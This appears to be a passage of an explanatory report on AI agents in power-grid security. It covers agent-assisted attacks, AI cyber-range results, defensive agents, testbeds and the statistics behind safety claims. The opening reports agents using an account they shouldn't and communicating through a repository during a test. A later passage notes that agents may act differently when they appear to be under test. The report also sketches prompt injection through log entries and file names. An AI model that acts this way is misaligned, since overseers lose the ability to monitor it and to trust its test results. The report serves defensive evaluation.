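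The utility should also decide in advance who can stop the agent and what they must establish before restarting it. OpenAI's staff understood on 27 June that agents were using the repository to communicate, but decided the alert didn't justify ending the test. After the crash a week later, they fixed the flaw and restarted without changing the agents. If a grid agent uses an account it shouldn't have, changing the password blocks that access, but the utility still has to find out why the agent looked for the account.

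## Attacks carried out with AI agents, and agents used for defence

Criminals and state-backed groups deliberately use AI agents in attacks, whereas no attacker directed the agents that broke into Hugging Face. On 30 November 2026, CISA warned that it had responded to "numerous" incidents in which attackers used agents to automate parts of a break-in. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA reported no power cuts or damaged equipment. Utilities can also use agents for defence, but responding to a false alarm on a grid can itself cause an outage.

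### Familiar techniques at greater speed

According to CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), the attackers used programs such as ARTEX and Cairn. An attacker types a goal in ordinary language, and the program's agents turn it into commands and run them. ARTEX has no language model of its own, so attackers connect it to one from an AI company. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the FBI most often found models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. ARTEX's creator released it in July 2026 for authorised security tests and withdrew it in October because attackers were abusing it, but copies still circulate.

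The FBI lists energy among the targeted industries. CISA didn't say how many incidents it had seen or how many involved power companies. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson also declined to say how many federal agencies were affected. The alert is good evidence that attackers use these tools against infrastructure, but it doesn't include a success rate.

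CISA judges that AI tools don't change attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they look for. They let attackers work faster, reach more organisations and try more routes into each one. A utility can therefore keep relying on familiar defences, such as prompt security updates, strong login checks and separate networks.

Greig reports that Amazon said Chinese hackers appeared to have used Cairn to find a previously unknown vulnerability while breaking into universities in Asia. Anthropic matched all 13,873 of its observations of malicious activity to a standard catalogue of attack techniques, but the catalogue has no entry for an agent that runs a whole attack and changes its plan along the way.

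In some cases, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection, according to MeriTalk. However, privileged access to an office or cloud system does not by itself give attackers access to OT.

The change in scale may matter most to small utilities. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, while agents are cheap enough to examine everyone closely. Suppose an agent had only a 1% chance of breaking into any one utility. If it tried 300 utilities and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

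$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%.$$

### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

In August 2026, American agencies described a threat much closer to physical equipment. NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), issued with CISA, the FBI and two other agencies, concerns programmable logic controllers (PLCs). These small industrial computers sit at level 1 of the Purdue model and run equipment such as pumps and valves.

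Attackers used AI to write scripts that can read and change the memory of Siemens S7 controllers, and disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. Energy was among the most targeted sectors. The agencies that reported this describe AI as a programming aid, so the case isn't evidence that agents can run such an attack themselves. They write that AI dramatically reduces the skill and time an attacker needs, but they give no measurements.

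The attackers also need a poorly protected controller. They look for ones with known vulnerabilities or weak passwords that they can reach from the internet or through a badly separated network. A utility can close most of these routes by keeping its controllers updated and off the internet.

The agencies judge that the attackers are probably exploring sites and testing their tools to prepare for later disruption. They report operations in which attackers wrote to controllers' memory as well as reading it. This is worrying because the same kind of access could stop a process or change a safety limit, though the agencies report no case in which it did.

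### Access, attempts and physical effects

Reports of these attacks sometimes fail to distinguish attempted access from successful access. In October 2026, attackers used ARTEX against ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a service used by many businesses. Infosecurity Magazine reports that they gained access to more than 2,250 customers' systems. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* describes the same figure as attempted sign-ins. This is the safer reading because Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) attributes a similar description to Microsoft.

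One claim does involve a physical effect. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Iran had used a Chinese AI model in cyberattacks that cut off refrigeration at French supermarkets. Freedom Bunker reports that he offered no evidence for the link to the model and that Chinese state media denied it.

Attackers can disrupt equipment without AI. *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Target Global Critical Infrastructure, Agencies Warn* (Smith, 2025) describes groups that, according to the agencies, used basic techniques, often against remote access tools with weak passwords. Some changed the settings of control devices, caused downtime and forced staff to work manually.

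| Case | Role of AI | What the attackers did | Confirmed physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in CISA's alert | Agents automated stages of the attacks | No details published | None reported |
| ConnectWise Cloud Backup | Attackers used ARTEX | Compromised the service and tried to enter customers' systems | None reported |
| Siemens S7 controllers | AI wrote scripts | Read from and wrote to controllers | None reported |
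| Pro-Russian groups | None reported | Changed settings on control devices | Some downtime |

The only confirmed disruption in the table came from attacks with no reported use of AI. This is somewhat reassuring about what attackers have done with agents so far, but it also means an agent wouldn't need new techniques to cause downtime at a badly protected site.

### Tests on a simulated industrial network

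AISI has measured how well AI models attack industrial networks in a simulation called Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview couldn't complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* says the model got stuck in the IT part of the network, so the failure doesn't show that it is bad at attacking operational technology (OT). GPT-5.5 failed at the same stage, according to The Decoder.

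AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. It also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The improvement came from an update to the same model, so a utility can't judge the threat only by watching for new product names.

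With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate on Cooling Tower is about 7% to 65%. The conditions also favoured the attacker. AISI told the model to attack, gave it a foothold inside a small network and allowed it up to 100 million tokens. Nobody defended the network, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI is building harder simulations with active defences, which should be much more informative for utilities.

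Even a successful attack on a control system might not cause a large power cut. Operators plan for the loss of a single component, so opening one breaker would often have little effect on customers. To black out a region, an attacker would probably have to act at several substations or wait until the grid was under strain. Cooling Tower doesn't test whether a model could work out which breakers to open.

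### What defensive agents do at utilities

Defenders could use agents to monitor networks, sort alarms and respond to attacks. Sorting alarms is the easiest of these uses to justify. Security staff must combine login records, network traffic and equipment data from separate systems, and Elastic found that two-thirds of security teams spend a full day a week on this work. An agent could assemble the evidence behind each alarm and suggest which alarms to examine first. It would only need to read data, which a utility could send out of its OT network through a one-way link.

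C2E2 (Communications and Cybersecurity for the Energy Edge), a project of Sandia National Laboratories and the US Energy Department, uses language models and other generative AI to prepare power grid data and show security staff when and where an attack is taking place. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026), C2E2 cuts data preparation from two months to a few hours and detects and locates threats with 95% accuracy.

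The Department describes C2E2 only as a source of information for operators. It doesn't describe the system taking any action against an attacker, such as disconnecting equipment or blocking accounts.

The 95% figure is difficult to use because the Department gives no test conditions. It could mean that C2E2 detects 95% of attacks, finds the right location in 95% of cases, or classifies 95% of all events correctly. A system could score well on the last measure and still miss every attack if attacks were rare. In the next phase, Sandia will study how to prevent fabricated outputs, which the Department warns could hide a real attack or create a false alarm.

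Defensive agents also read material that attackers can write. An attacker could put a prompt injection in a file name, login record or error message, falsely stating that an intrusion is an approved test. If the agent only sorts alarms, the injection could cause it to give a real alarm low priority. An agent that can disconnect equipment could do more damage, because an attacker might cause it to disconnect a healthy substation.

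### Waiting for a person or acting at once

Roth points out that an alarm can arrive in seconds, but deciding to take a working system offline can still take an hour. That hour is acceptable if the alarm comes early and attackers need three hours to gain privileged access, but too long if they start using stolen credentials after eight minutes. The FBI's 90-day Countershift campaign, which is open to utilities, includes the advice to "defend at machine speed", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks*.

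A mistaken response by a defensive agent might lock an employee out of a laptop in an office, but in operational technology (OT) it could cut the link between the control room and a substation. Power would normally keep flowing and the relays would still protect the equipment, but operators could no longer see the substation's measurements or switch its breakers remotely. If a line then became overloaded, they might have only 15 to 30 minutes to get a crew there.

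A worked example shows how the balance depends on false alarms. All the figures in it are assumptions chosen for illustration:

- People and programs log in remotely to a utility's OT 50,000 times a year, and two of those logins are attacks.
- A defensive agent flags 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate logins.
- If the utility waits an hour for a person to decide, a detected attack has a 10% chance of causing an outage.

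The agent would flag an average of 1.9 attacks and 50 legitimate logins a year, so about 96% of its alarms would be false. An automatic response reduces the number of outages if

$$1.9\,(0.10 - h) > 50\,q,$$

where $h$ is the chance that an attack still causes an outage after the response, and $q$ is the chance that the response to a false alarm causes one. The table compares two possible responses.

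| Automatic response | Assumed $h$ | Assumed $q$ | Outages prevented per year | Outages caused per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the suspicious session | 5% | 0.01% | 0.095 | 0.005 |
| Cut all remote control of the substation | 2% | 1% | 0.152 | 0.500 |

Cutting remote control stops more attacks than ending the session, but overall it would add roughly one outage every three years, whereas ending the session would prevent about one every eleven years. All outages count equally in these figures, although an attacker might cause a much larger one than a mistaken disconnection would.

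More frequent attacks would strengthen the case for automation. With 20 attacks a year instead of two, cutting remote control would prevent 1.52 outages and still cause only 0.5. The kind of growth CISA describes could therefore justify responses that would have done more harm than good at the lower attack rate.

The false-alarm rate matters just as much. If the agent wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate logins, it would raise about 2,500 false alarms a year, or nearly seven a day. At that rate, even ending sessions would cause more outages than it prevented. Attackers can also trigger alarms on purpose. If each alarm cut off a substation, an attacker without access to any breakers could use the alarms to stop the control room from monitoring those substations.

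Decoys such as fake controllers could provide more reliable alarms, because nobody has a normal reason to log in to one and most contacts would deserve attention. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre expects current attack agents to fall for decoys because the agents favour speed over stealth, Help Net Security reports. If a decoy caught only 30% of the two attacks each year and raised one false alarm a year, cutting remote control whenever it raised an alarm would prevent 0.048 outages a year and cause 0.01. Attackers may learn to recognise decoys, and the Cloud Security Alliance warns that defenders will have to keep changing them.

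### Responses that a utility could automate

A response is a good candidate for automation if operators can reverse it within seconds and a mistake would not impair their view or control of the grid. Saving evidence and raising the priority of an alarm both qualify. A utility could probably also automate blocking new remote logins by suppliers and ending supplier sessions that no work order explains. The control room should be able to lift these blocks without waiting for the security team.

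Some of these actions are harder to reverse than they look. Ending a supplier's session halfway through a software update could leave a controller unusable. The program should check for an approved update before it acts, and pass the case to a person if it finds one. Records of approved updates can also help detect an attack, because the NSA and its partners list changes without a matching work order as a warning sign.

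A person, rather than an AI agent, should normally decide whether to cut a substation's control link, shut down a SCADA server or lock an operator's account. CISA recommends naming staff who can carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions". An operator on shift could then check that the grid can run without the control link and cut it after one phone call, without waiting for a meeting. The utility could rehearse these steps along with its isolation plans.

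Opening breakers, tripping generators and changing relay settings are poor choices for an automatic response to a cyber alarm because they can immediately cut off customers or remove protection. Relays should still trip automatically on electrical faults.

A utility can also limit the damage from mistakes it fails to prevent. It could restrict the program to acting at one substation at a time, and suspend automatic responses when contingency analysis shows that the grid is close to its limits. A false alarm or a deliberate flood of them would then affect only one site. An attacker could exploit these rules by striking several substations together or waiting for a heatwave, so staff would need to be ready to take over at those times.

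Most of these responses don't need a language model to trigger them. A fixed rule can block a write command to a controller from any computer that isn't an approved engineering workstation, and text planted in a log can't change how the rule works. An agent could still investigate the alarm and explain it to the operator. Roth proposes the simpler step of removing every connection, feature and supplier account that the organisation doesn't need. If a substation has no remote supplier access, staff don't have to decide whether to cut off that access during an incident.

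## Testing an agent before it is trusted with a grid

In July 2026, the US Energy Department and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory released Stormbreaker, a testbed for language models and agents in power systems and operational technology. CESER (2026), the department's cyber security and emergency response office, intends it for utilities, grid operators, technology vendors and national laboratories. They can use it to test how well an agent supports defenders or how much it would help an attacker. The announcement included no test results, and neither CESER nor Livermore appears to have published any since.

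### Why a model's score says little about an agent

A typical benchmark ranks several language models on the same fixed problems. CESER points out that this varies only the model, while an agent's performance also depends on its standing instructions, the user's request, any written guidance for particular tasks, the tools it can call and the environment it works in.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems* (Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles, 2026) describes a test in which two models used the same grid-analysis software to find every bus on a 100-bus grid that could supply a new load of 100 MW and 10 MVAr. (MVAr is the unit of reactive power, which does no useful work but strongly affects voltage.) A GPT-5.4 model succeeded in all ten attempts, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in five. In the other five, DeepSeek left out the 10 MVAr, detected the mistake and requested a corrected calculation.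 But the software had stored the earlier results under a label that ignored reactive power, so it returned the same wrong numbers. DeepSeek would probably have recovered from its mistake if the label had included reactive power.

The environment can matter just as much. Al-Refai and colleagues describe a drone benchmark in which leading models scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for completing missions and following safety rules, but their performance fell by as much as 30% to 40% when the communication network was poor.

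Stormbreaker's first method, configuration transfer, measures such effects by changing one or more components while keeping the rest fixed. A utility could give its switching agent the same 200 outage requests twice, first with current measurements and then with measurements that arrive ten minutes late. If the number of dangerous orders rose from 2 to 14, the delay would be the likely cause.

Testers can keep the number of tests manageable by starting from one baseline and changing one component at a time. With three models, four sets of instructions, five sets of tools and ten grid states, this takes 19 tests instead of the 600 needed to cover every combination. But it can miss effects that appear only when components change together. In NRT-Bench, for example, the same guardrails and safety adviser protected one model well and another badly. Testers should therefore vary the model and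 its safeguards together.

### Making a task harder until the agent fails

The second method, limit discovery, makes a scenario harder until the agent can't handle it. Tsybina and colleagues published a test of this kind, separate from Stormbreaker. They planned 480 runs, ten for each combination of two models, six difficulty levels and four grid sizes. The difficulty level is the number of operations the agent must perform in sequence, each using the result of the one before. Finding buses for a new load is level 1. Testing outages near a new load one at a time is level 3, and testing every pair of outages and proposing remedies is level 6.

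The agents solved only levels 1 and 2, and only on grids of 100 and 1,000 buses. They returned nothing on grids of 10,000 and 100,000 buses, or at level 3 and above.

The limit on grid size came from the software, which copied the whole network for each bus it tested, so ten times as many buses meant roughly a hundred times as much work. It also sent the model a list of every network element, which was more text than the model could process. Tsybina and colleagues report that a newer version can answer level 1 and 2 questions on the 10,000-bus grid, but they haven't published those results.

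At level 3, the agents lacked suitable tools and guidance. The GPT-5.4 agent used 50,000 to 100,000 tokens per attempt, mostly to work out what counts as a contingency, and never sent one to the solver. Either a better model or a ready-made tool for contingency analysis might have been enough. An agent's limit depends on its model, tools and guidance together, so a utility has to test for it again whenever it changes a major part.

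Ten successful attempts are weak evidence that an agent is reliable, even on tasks below its limit. The result also depends on what the testers count as a success. When the agents in this study offered unrequested advice, such as which solution was cheapest, it didn't match the solver's numbers, even in runs that counted as correct.

### Mjölnir and TAIGR

Stormbreaker extends an earlier Livermore testbed called Mjölnir, which CESER (2026) announced in April. Users upload an AI model used in energy operations or planning, and Mjölnir subjects it to attacks. The testbed measures how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely, how readily it exposes private data, and how it performs after a failure or compromise. Users can then compare models to see which is more robust and by how much.

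Testing an uploaded file works well for a conventional model, such as one that forecasts load, because the file contains most of what determines the model's behaviour. For an agent, the file would leave out the tools, the instructions and the contractor's reports.

Idaho National Laboratory's programme, Testing for AI Grid Resilience (TAIGR), can use real equipment on the laboratory's full-scale test grid, which runs at up to 138 kilovolts (Huffman, 2025, *TAIGR*). The laboratory's researchers want to find out what happens when AI-based grid management receives bad data, comes under attack or makes plausible but wrong recommendations. At TAIGR's first workshop, many vendors acknowledged that they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks of their AI tools.

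| | Mjölnir | Stormbreaker | TAIGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it tests | An uploaded AI model | A language model or agent, with its instructions and tools | AI-based grid management |
| Where | A software platform | Configurable power-system and OT environments | A physical test grid |
| What users can learn | How vulnerable the model is to attack | What changes the agent's performance and where it fails | How the AI behaves with real equipment |

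TAIGR is voluntary, like the Energy Department's existing security tests for industrial control equipment. In August 2025 TAIGR's working groups still had to develop their test procedures, so the programme, like Stormbreaker, can't yet show utilities which agents are safe.

### How many clean trials a safety claim needs

Suppose a utility wants to show that its agent writes a dangerous switching order less than once in 10,000 orders. The formula applied earlier to the Greek assistant's clean runs also gives an upper bound on the failure rate. After $n$ independent trials without a failure, the bound at 95% confidence is

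$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For a bound of one in 10,000, $n$ has to be about 30,000. The table shows how long a utility that writes 40 switching orders a day would need to collect the trials from real work.

| Claimed upper bound on failures | Clean trials needed | Time at 40 orders a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 8 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 75 days |
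| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 21 years |

A target of one in 10,000 isn't especially demanding. At 40 orders a day, it would allow one or two dangerous orders a year to reach the operator.

An agent whose failure rate is within the limit can also fail the test. If its true failure rate were one in 20,000, half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. If it failed once, the utility would need about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim. If testers corrected the fault, they would have to restart the count, because the corrected agent is a different system from the one that passed the earlier trials.

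An action gate could reduce this burden. If the agent writes a dangerous order at most once in 100 times and the gate misses at most one in 100 of those orders, a dangerous order gets through at most about once in 10,000 times. Supporting each of the two 1-in-100 rates takes only about 300 trials without a failure. But this calculation holds only if the gate catches the agent's dangerous orders at least as reliably as it catches others. False data that misleads both the agent and the gate breaks that condition, as Xia's test with solar readings showed.

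### Why 30,000 clean trials can still mislead

Testers would probably produce 30,000 scenarios by writing a few hundred and varying them. Suppose they write 300 and make 100 versions of each, with slightly different loads or wording. An agent that understands one version will usually understand the others, so the trials aren't independent. Survey statisticians use a correction for this kind of clustering, which gives a rough effective number of trials:

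$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of versions and $\rho$ measures how alike their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If $\rho = 0.5$, the 30,000 trials are worth about 594, and the bound rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 200. Testers can't estimate $\rho$ from a clean record, because they need some failures to see whether failures cluster. The most cautious assumption is that only the 300 original scenarios count, which gives a bound of one in 100.

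A representative test set can miss failures in rare grid states. If one switching order in 1,000 is written during a severe storm, such a set of 30,000 trials includes about 30 storm cases. Even if the agent passes all 30, its orders could still be dangerous in almost one storm case in ten. Its overall failure rate would be about one in 10,000, so the utility's claim would be true, but a storm that required 50 orders in a day could produce around five dangerous ones.

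The utility can test the agent on storms separately, but someone has to design realistic scenarios. Al-Refai and colleagues found that most published tests of power-system agents use standard networks, curated tasks or past disturbance records, and leave out corrupted measurements, outdated network diagrams and failed tools. They cite GAIA, a language model for grid dispatchers. In rare events, its correct recommendations could come late or not sound urgent enough.

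Passing random tests is weaker evidence of safety against attackers, because they don't choose scenarios at random. If one wording in a million would make the agent write a dangerous order, 30,000 random wordings have only about a 3% chance of including it. An attacker with a copy of the same model can search for that wording and, once they find it, use it every time. In NRT-Bench, live attackers, who could adapt, succeeded more often than recorded attacks.

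A failure rate measured on ordinary requests shouldn't be used to support a claim about security. It would be more informative for a utility to report how long skilled attackers tried to compromise the agent, what they knew about it, and how many attempts they needed. Even if they failed, another attacker may succeed.

### Retesting after a model update

A supplier may replace an agent's language model several times a year. Strictly, trials of the old model are not evidence about the new one, so the count of trials restarts at zero. According to the trade magazine Professional Security, the OT guidance from CISA and its partners advises operators to test AI models continuously, but this advice doesn't settle how much of the evidence from earlier trials a utility may still rely on.

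Stormbreaker's configuration transfer suggests a compromise in which testers change only the model and replay a sample of old cases. If the new version makes no new dangerous mistakes in 3,000 cases, its rate of new mistakes is probably below one in 1,000. Even if the old version had met the target of one in 10,000, the utility could then claim a total rate of only about one in 900 for the new version. A short replay can show that an update has made the agent much worse, but it can't show that the agent still meets the target.

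A full retest in simulation may still be practical. Some of the more difficult attempts by Tsybina and colleagues' agents took 300 to 400 seconds. At that speed, 30,000 trials would take three and a half to four and a half months if run one after another, or less than two days with 100 copies running at once. At 160,000 tokens each, the trials would use 4.8 billion tokens. The simulator would have to score the results automatically, since nobody could read 30,000 switching orders after every update.

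If developers keep correcting an agent's mistakes on a fixed set of scenarios, it will eventually do well on those scenarios but perhaps no better on others. Testers would need to keep some scenarios secret from developers and replace them regularly.

Evidence from real work is much harder to renew. If a utility spent two years collecting 30,000 clean orders, that record would no longer count as evidence once the model was updated. The utility could ask the supplier to keep one version available for several years, but would then miss improvements, possibly including better resistance to prompt injection. Tests of the action gate remain more useful because its code doesn't change. But a new model may propose different unsafe actions, and a gate that blocks severe overloads can still miss small ones.

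### Defining the conditions an agent is approved for

Engineers of automated cars define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system may drive, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Al-Refai and colleagues cite the car safety standard ISO 21448, which calls for developers to define this domain, detect when the system has left it and switch to a safe fallback. They found no field in which researchers had mapped the limits of their agents this systematically.

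A utility could write some of the conditions for a switching agent as rules that ordinary code can check:

- The network has no more than 1,000 buses and no unplanned outages.
- Every measurement is less than a minute old.
- The load is below 90% of the line limits after any single outage.
- The software versions and network records match those in the tests.

The text an agent reads is harder to cover in tests than measurements are. A program can check the age of a measurement, but it can't check whether a contractor's report falls within the range of reports used in testing. A utility could require contractors to choose from fixed options on a form instead of writing freely. This would make the tests more meaningful and reduce the risk of prompt injection, but it would remove some of the flexibility that made an agent attractive.

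Narrow conditions are easier to test, but they make the agent stop more often. Under the rules above, it would stop at the first unplanned outage in a storm, and operators would have to write every order by hand on their busiest day. Wider conditions would avoid that, but the utility would need to run thousands of storm trials.

Views also differ on what should determine an agent's authority. Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Cognito Framework Workbook*, an Idaho National Laboratory guide for utilities, sort possible uses of AI by how serious the consequences of failure would be and match safeguards to them. Al-Refai and colleagues want explicit boundaries between advice, actions that an operator approves and autonomous control, but suggest that some systems could earn more autonomy through good performance.

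Earning autonomy that way would be slow. Thirty days without a failure, at 40 orders a day, would support a claim that the agent fails no more than about once in 400 orders. The record would also reflect only that month's conditions, so a clean record in April would be weak evidence of how the agent would perform in a July heatwave.

### From a simulator to a real grid

Simulators are the only practical way to run tens of thousands of trials, but they can leave out the difficulties that matter most. Tsybina and colleagues warn that the usual archive versions of the standard IEEE test networks have effectively unlimited line capacity. An agent tested on an unmodified version never has to deal with an overloaded line. They added realistic limits to their own network, which they built by joining copies of a 100-bus block. That network tests whether an agent can handle a large grid, but a real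 10,000-bus grid is much less regular.

The documents in a simulation can also be too tidy. *PowerBench* contains 24,939 operational documents and more than 13 million hourly measurements, all synthetic because utilities keep their data confidential. The best model reached 74.2% accuracy on the benchmark's tasks, but it could well score lower on a utility's own archive if that archive is full of old equipment names, missing pages and contradictory notes.

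Idaho's test grid can show what happens when a breaker sticks or a measurement arrives late. But if each trial took half an hour, 30,000 trials would take more than seven years of eight-hour working days. A test grid on one site also can't reproduce a disturbance that spreads across several states.

The physical grid may be more useful for checking the simulator. Engineers could run the same 50 scenarios on both and compare the results. If all 50 matched, the two could still disagree in up to about 6% of similar scenarios. Fifty matches would be good evidence for an advisory tool, but far too few to validate a simulated failure rate of one in 10,000.

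A utility could also have the agent write orders alongside its staff for a period without carrying out any of the agent's orders. The agent would read real documents and measurements at no risk to the grid. Twenty utilities with 40 orders a day each could collect 30,000 cases in about five weeks, if they all used the same version and agreed to share their data. However, those five weeks might not include a heatwave or an ice storm, and the grid would never react to the agent's decisions. The agencies also warn that agents can act differently when they appear to be under test, so the agent might behave differently once its orders took effect.

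Al-Refai and colleagues want developers to check their assurance methods against real incidents as well as benchmarks. A utility could start with its own switching errors from the past ten years and test whether the agent would have repeated them.

### Functional safety and language models

Engineers already have standards for equipment whose failure could injure someone. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. At the highest level, a protective function that acts only occasionally must fail fewer than one in 10,000 of the times it is needed.

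A language model might meet IEC 61508's target failure rate in a test and still not satisfy the standard. The standard distinguishes random hardware failures, which engineers can describe with a failure rate, from design faults, which they have to prevent through careful specification, review and testing. In conventional software, a reviewer can trace the rule "never re-energise a line before the crew reports clear" to particular lines of code, but no one can point to which of a language model's billions of learned numbers implement it.

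ISO 21448 fits language models better because it covers hazards where no component has failed but the system's abilities or specification fall short, as when an agent misreads a contractor's report. Engineers can use the standard to search for such hazards, but they can't determine from it alone how many they have missed.

CISA and its partners avoid the problem by advising utilities to keep language models out of safety decisions. The utility would then apply the functional-safety standard to the interlocks, relays and action gate, and treat the agent as an unreliable source of requests. Al-Refai and colleagues similarly find that agents are most trustworthy when independently verifiable tools do the calculations and enforce the limits.

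This arrangement protects against exceeding physical limits that the gate can calculate. It offers less protection to a crew working on a line that the records wrongly list as de-energized, so the crew still needs its own voltage tester.

### Five dimensions of trust and graded certification

Al-Refai and colleagues organise the evidence about an agent under five dimensions of trust. They recommend reporting measures such as the rate of unsafe actions, the completeness of records and the usefulness of explanations alongside task success. Applied to the switching agent, the dimensions might look like this:

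| Dimension | Possible measurement |
|---|---|
| Safety and constraint satisfaction | Share of orders that would exceed a limit or endanger a crew, and how severely |
| Robustness and reliability | The same share when data is missing, records are outdated or tools fail |
| Transparency and interpretability | Whether operators find more mistakes when they can read the agent's explanation |
| Accountability and auditability | Share of orders that investigators can trace from the request to the final command |
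| Privacy and security | Share of attacks that alter an order or extract confidential grid data |

Measuring only task success can hide serious problems. In one evaluation, agents completed 24.3% of their tasks, but only 15.0% without breaking a safety policy, so more than a third of the completed tasks involved a violation.

They also propose graded certification for agents, modelled on aviation and car safety. In those industries, systems whose failure would have worse consequences must meet a higher level of assurance, and engineers and regulators elsewhere can understand what each level means. Agents have no equivalent, so there is no common scale for comparing a grid agent's test results with a drone planner's.

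Al-Refai and colleagues propose comparing uses by the consequences of an action, the time available to respond, the amount of human oversight and similar factors. An agent that looks up outage records might then need a few hundred clean trials, while one that operates breakers would need tens of thousands, along with tests by skilled attackers and a certified gate. They present this as a direction for research and don't define the grades, the failure rates or who would issue the certificates. Jones and colleagues' four consequence levels could serve as a starting point, although utilities apply them to themselves.

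A certificate that applies everywhere is also hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind Stormbreaker. If an agent's performance depends on its tools, instructions and environment, a result from one utility may not hold at another with different network records and a different data archive. The certificate would have to specify the exact configuration and operating conditions, and each buyer would have to repeat at least some of the tests on its own system.
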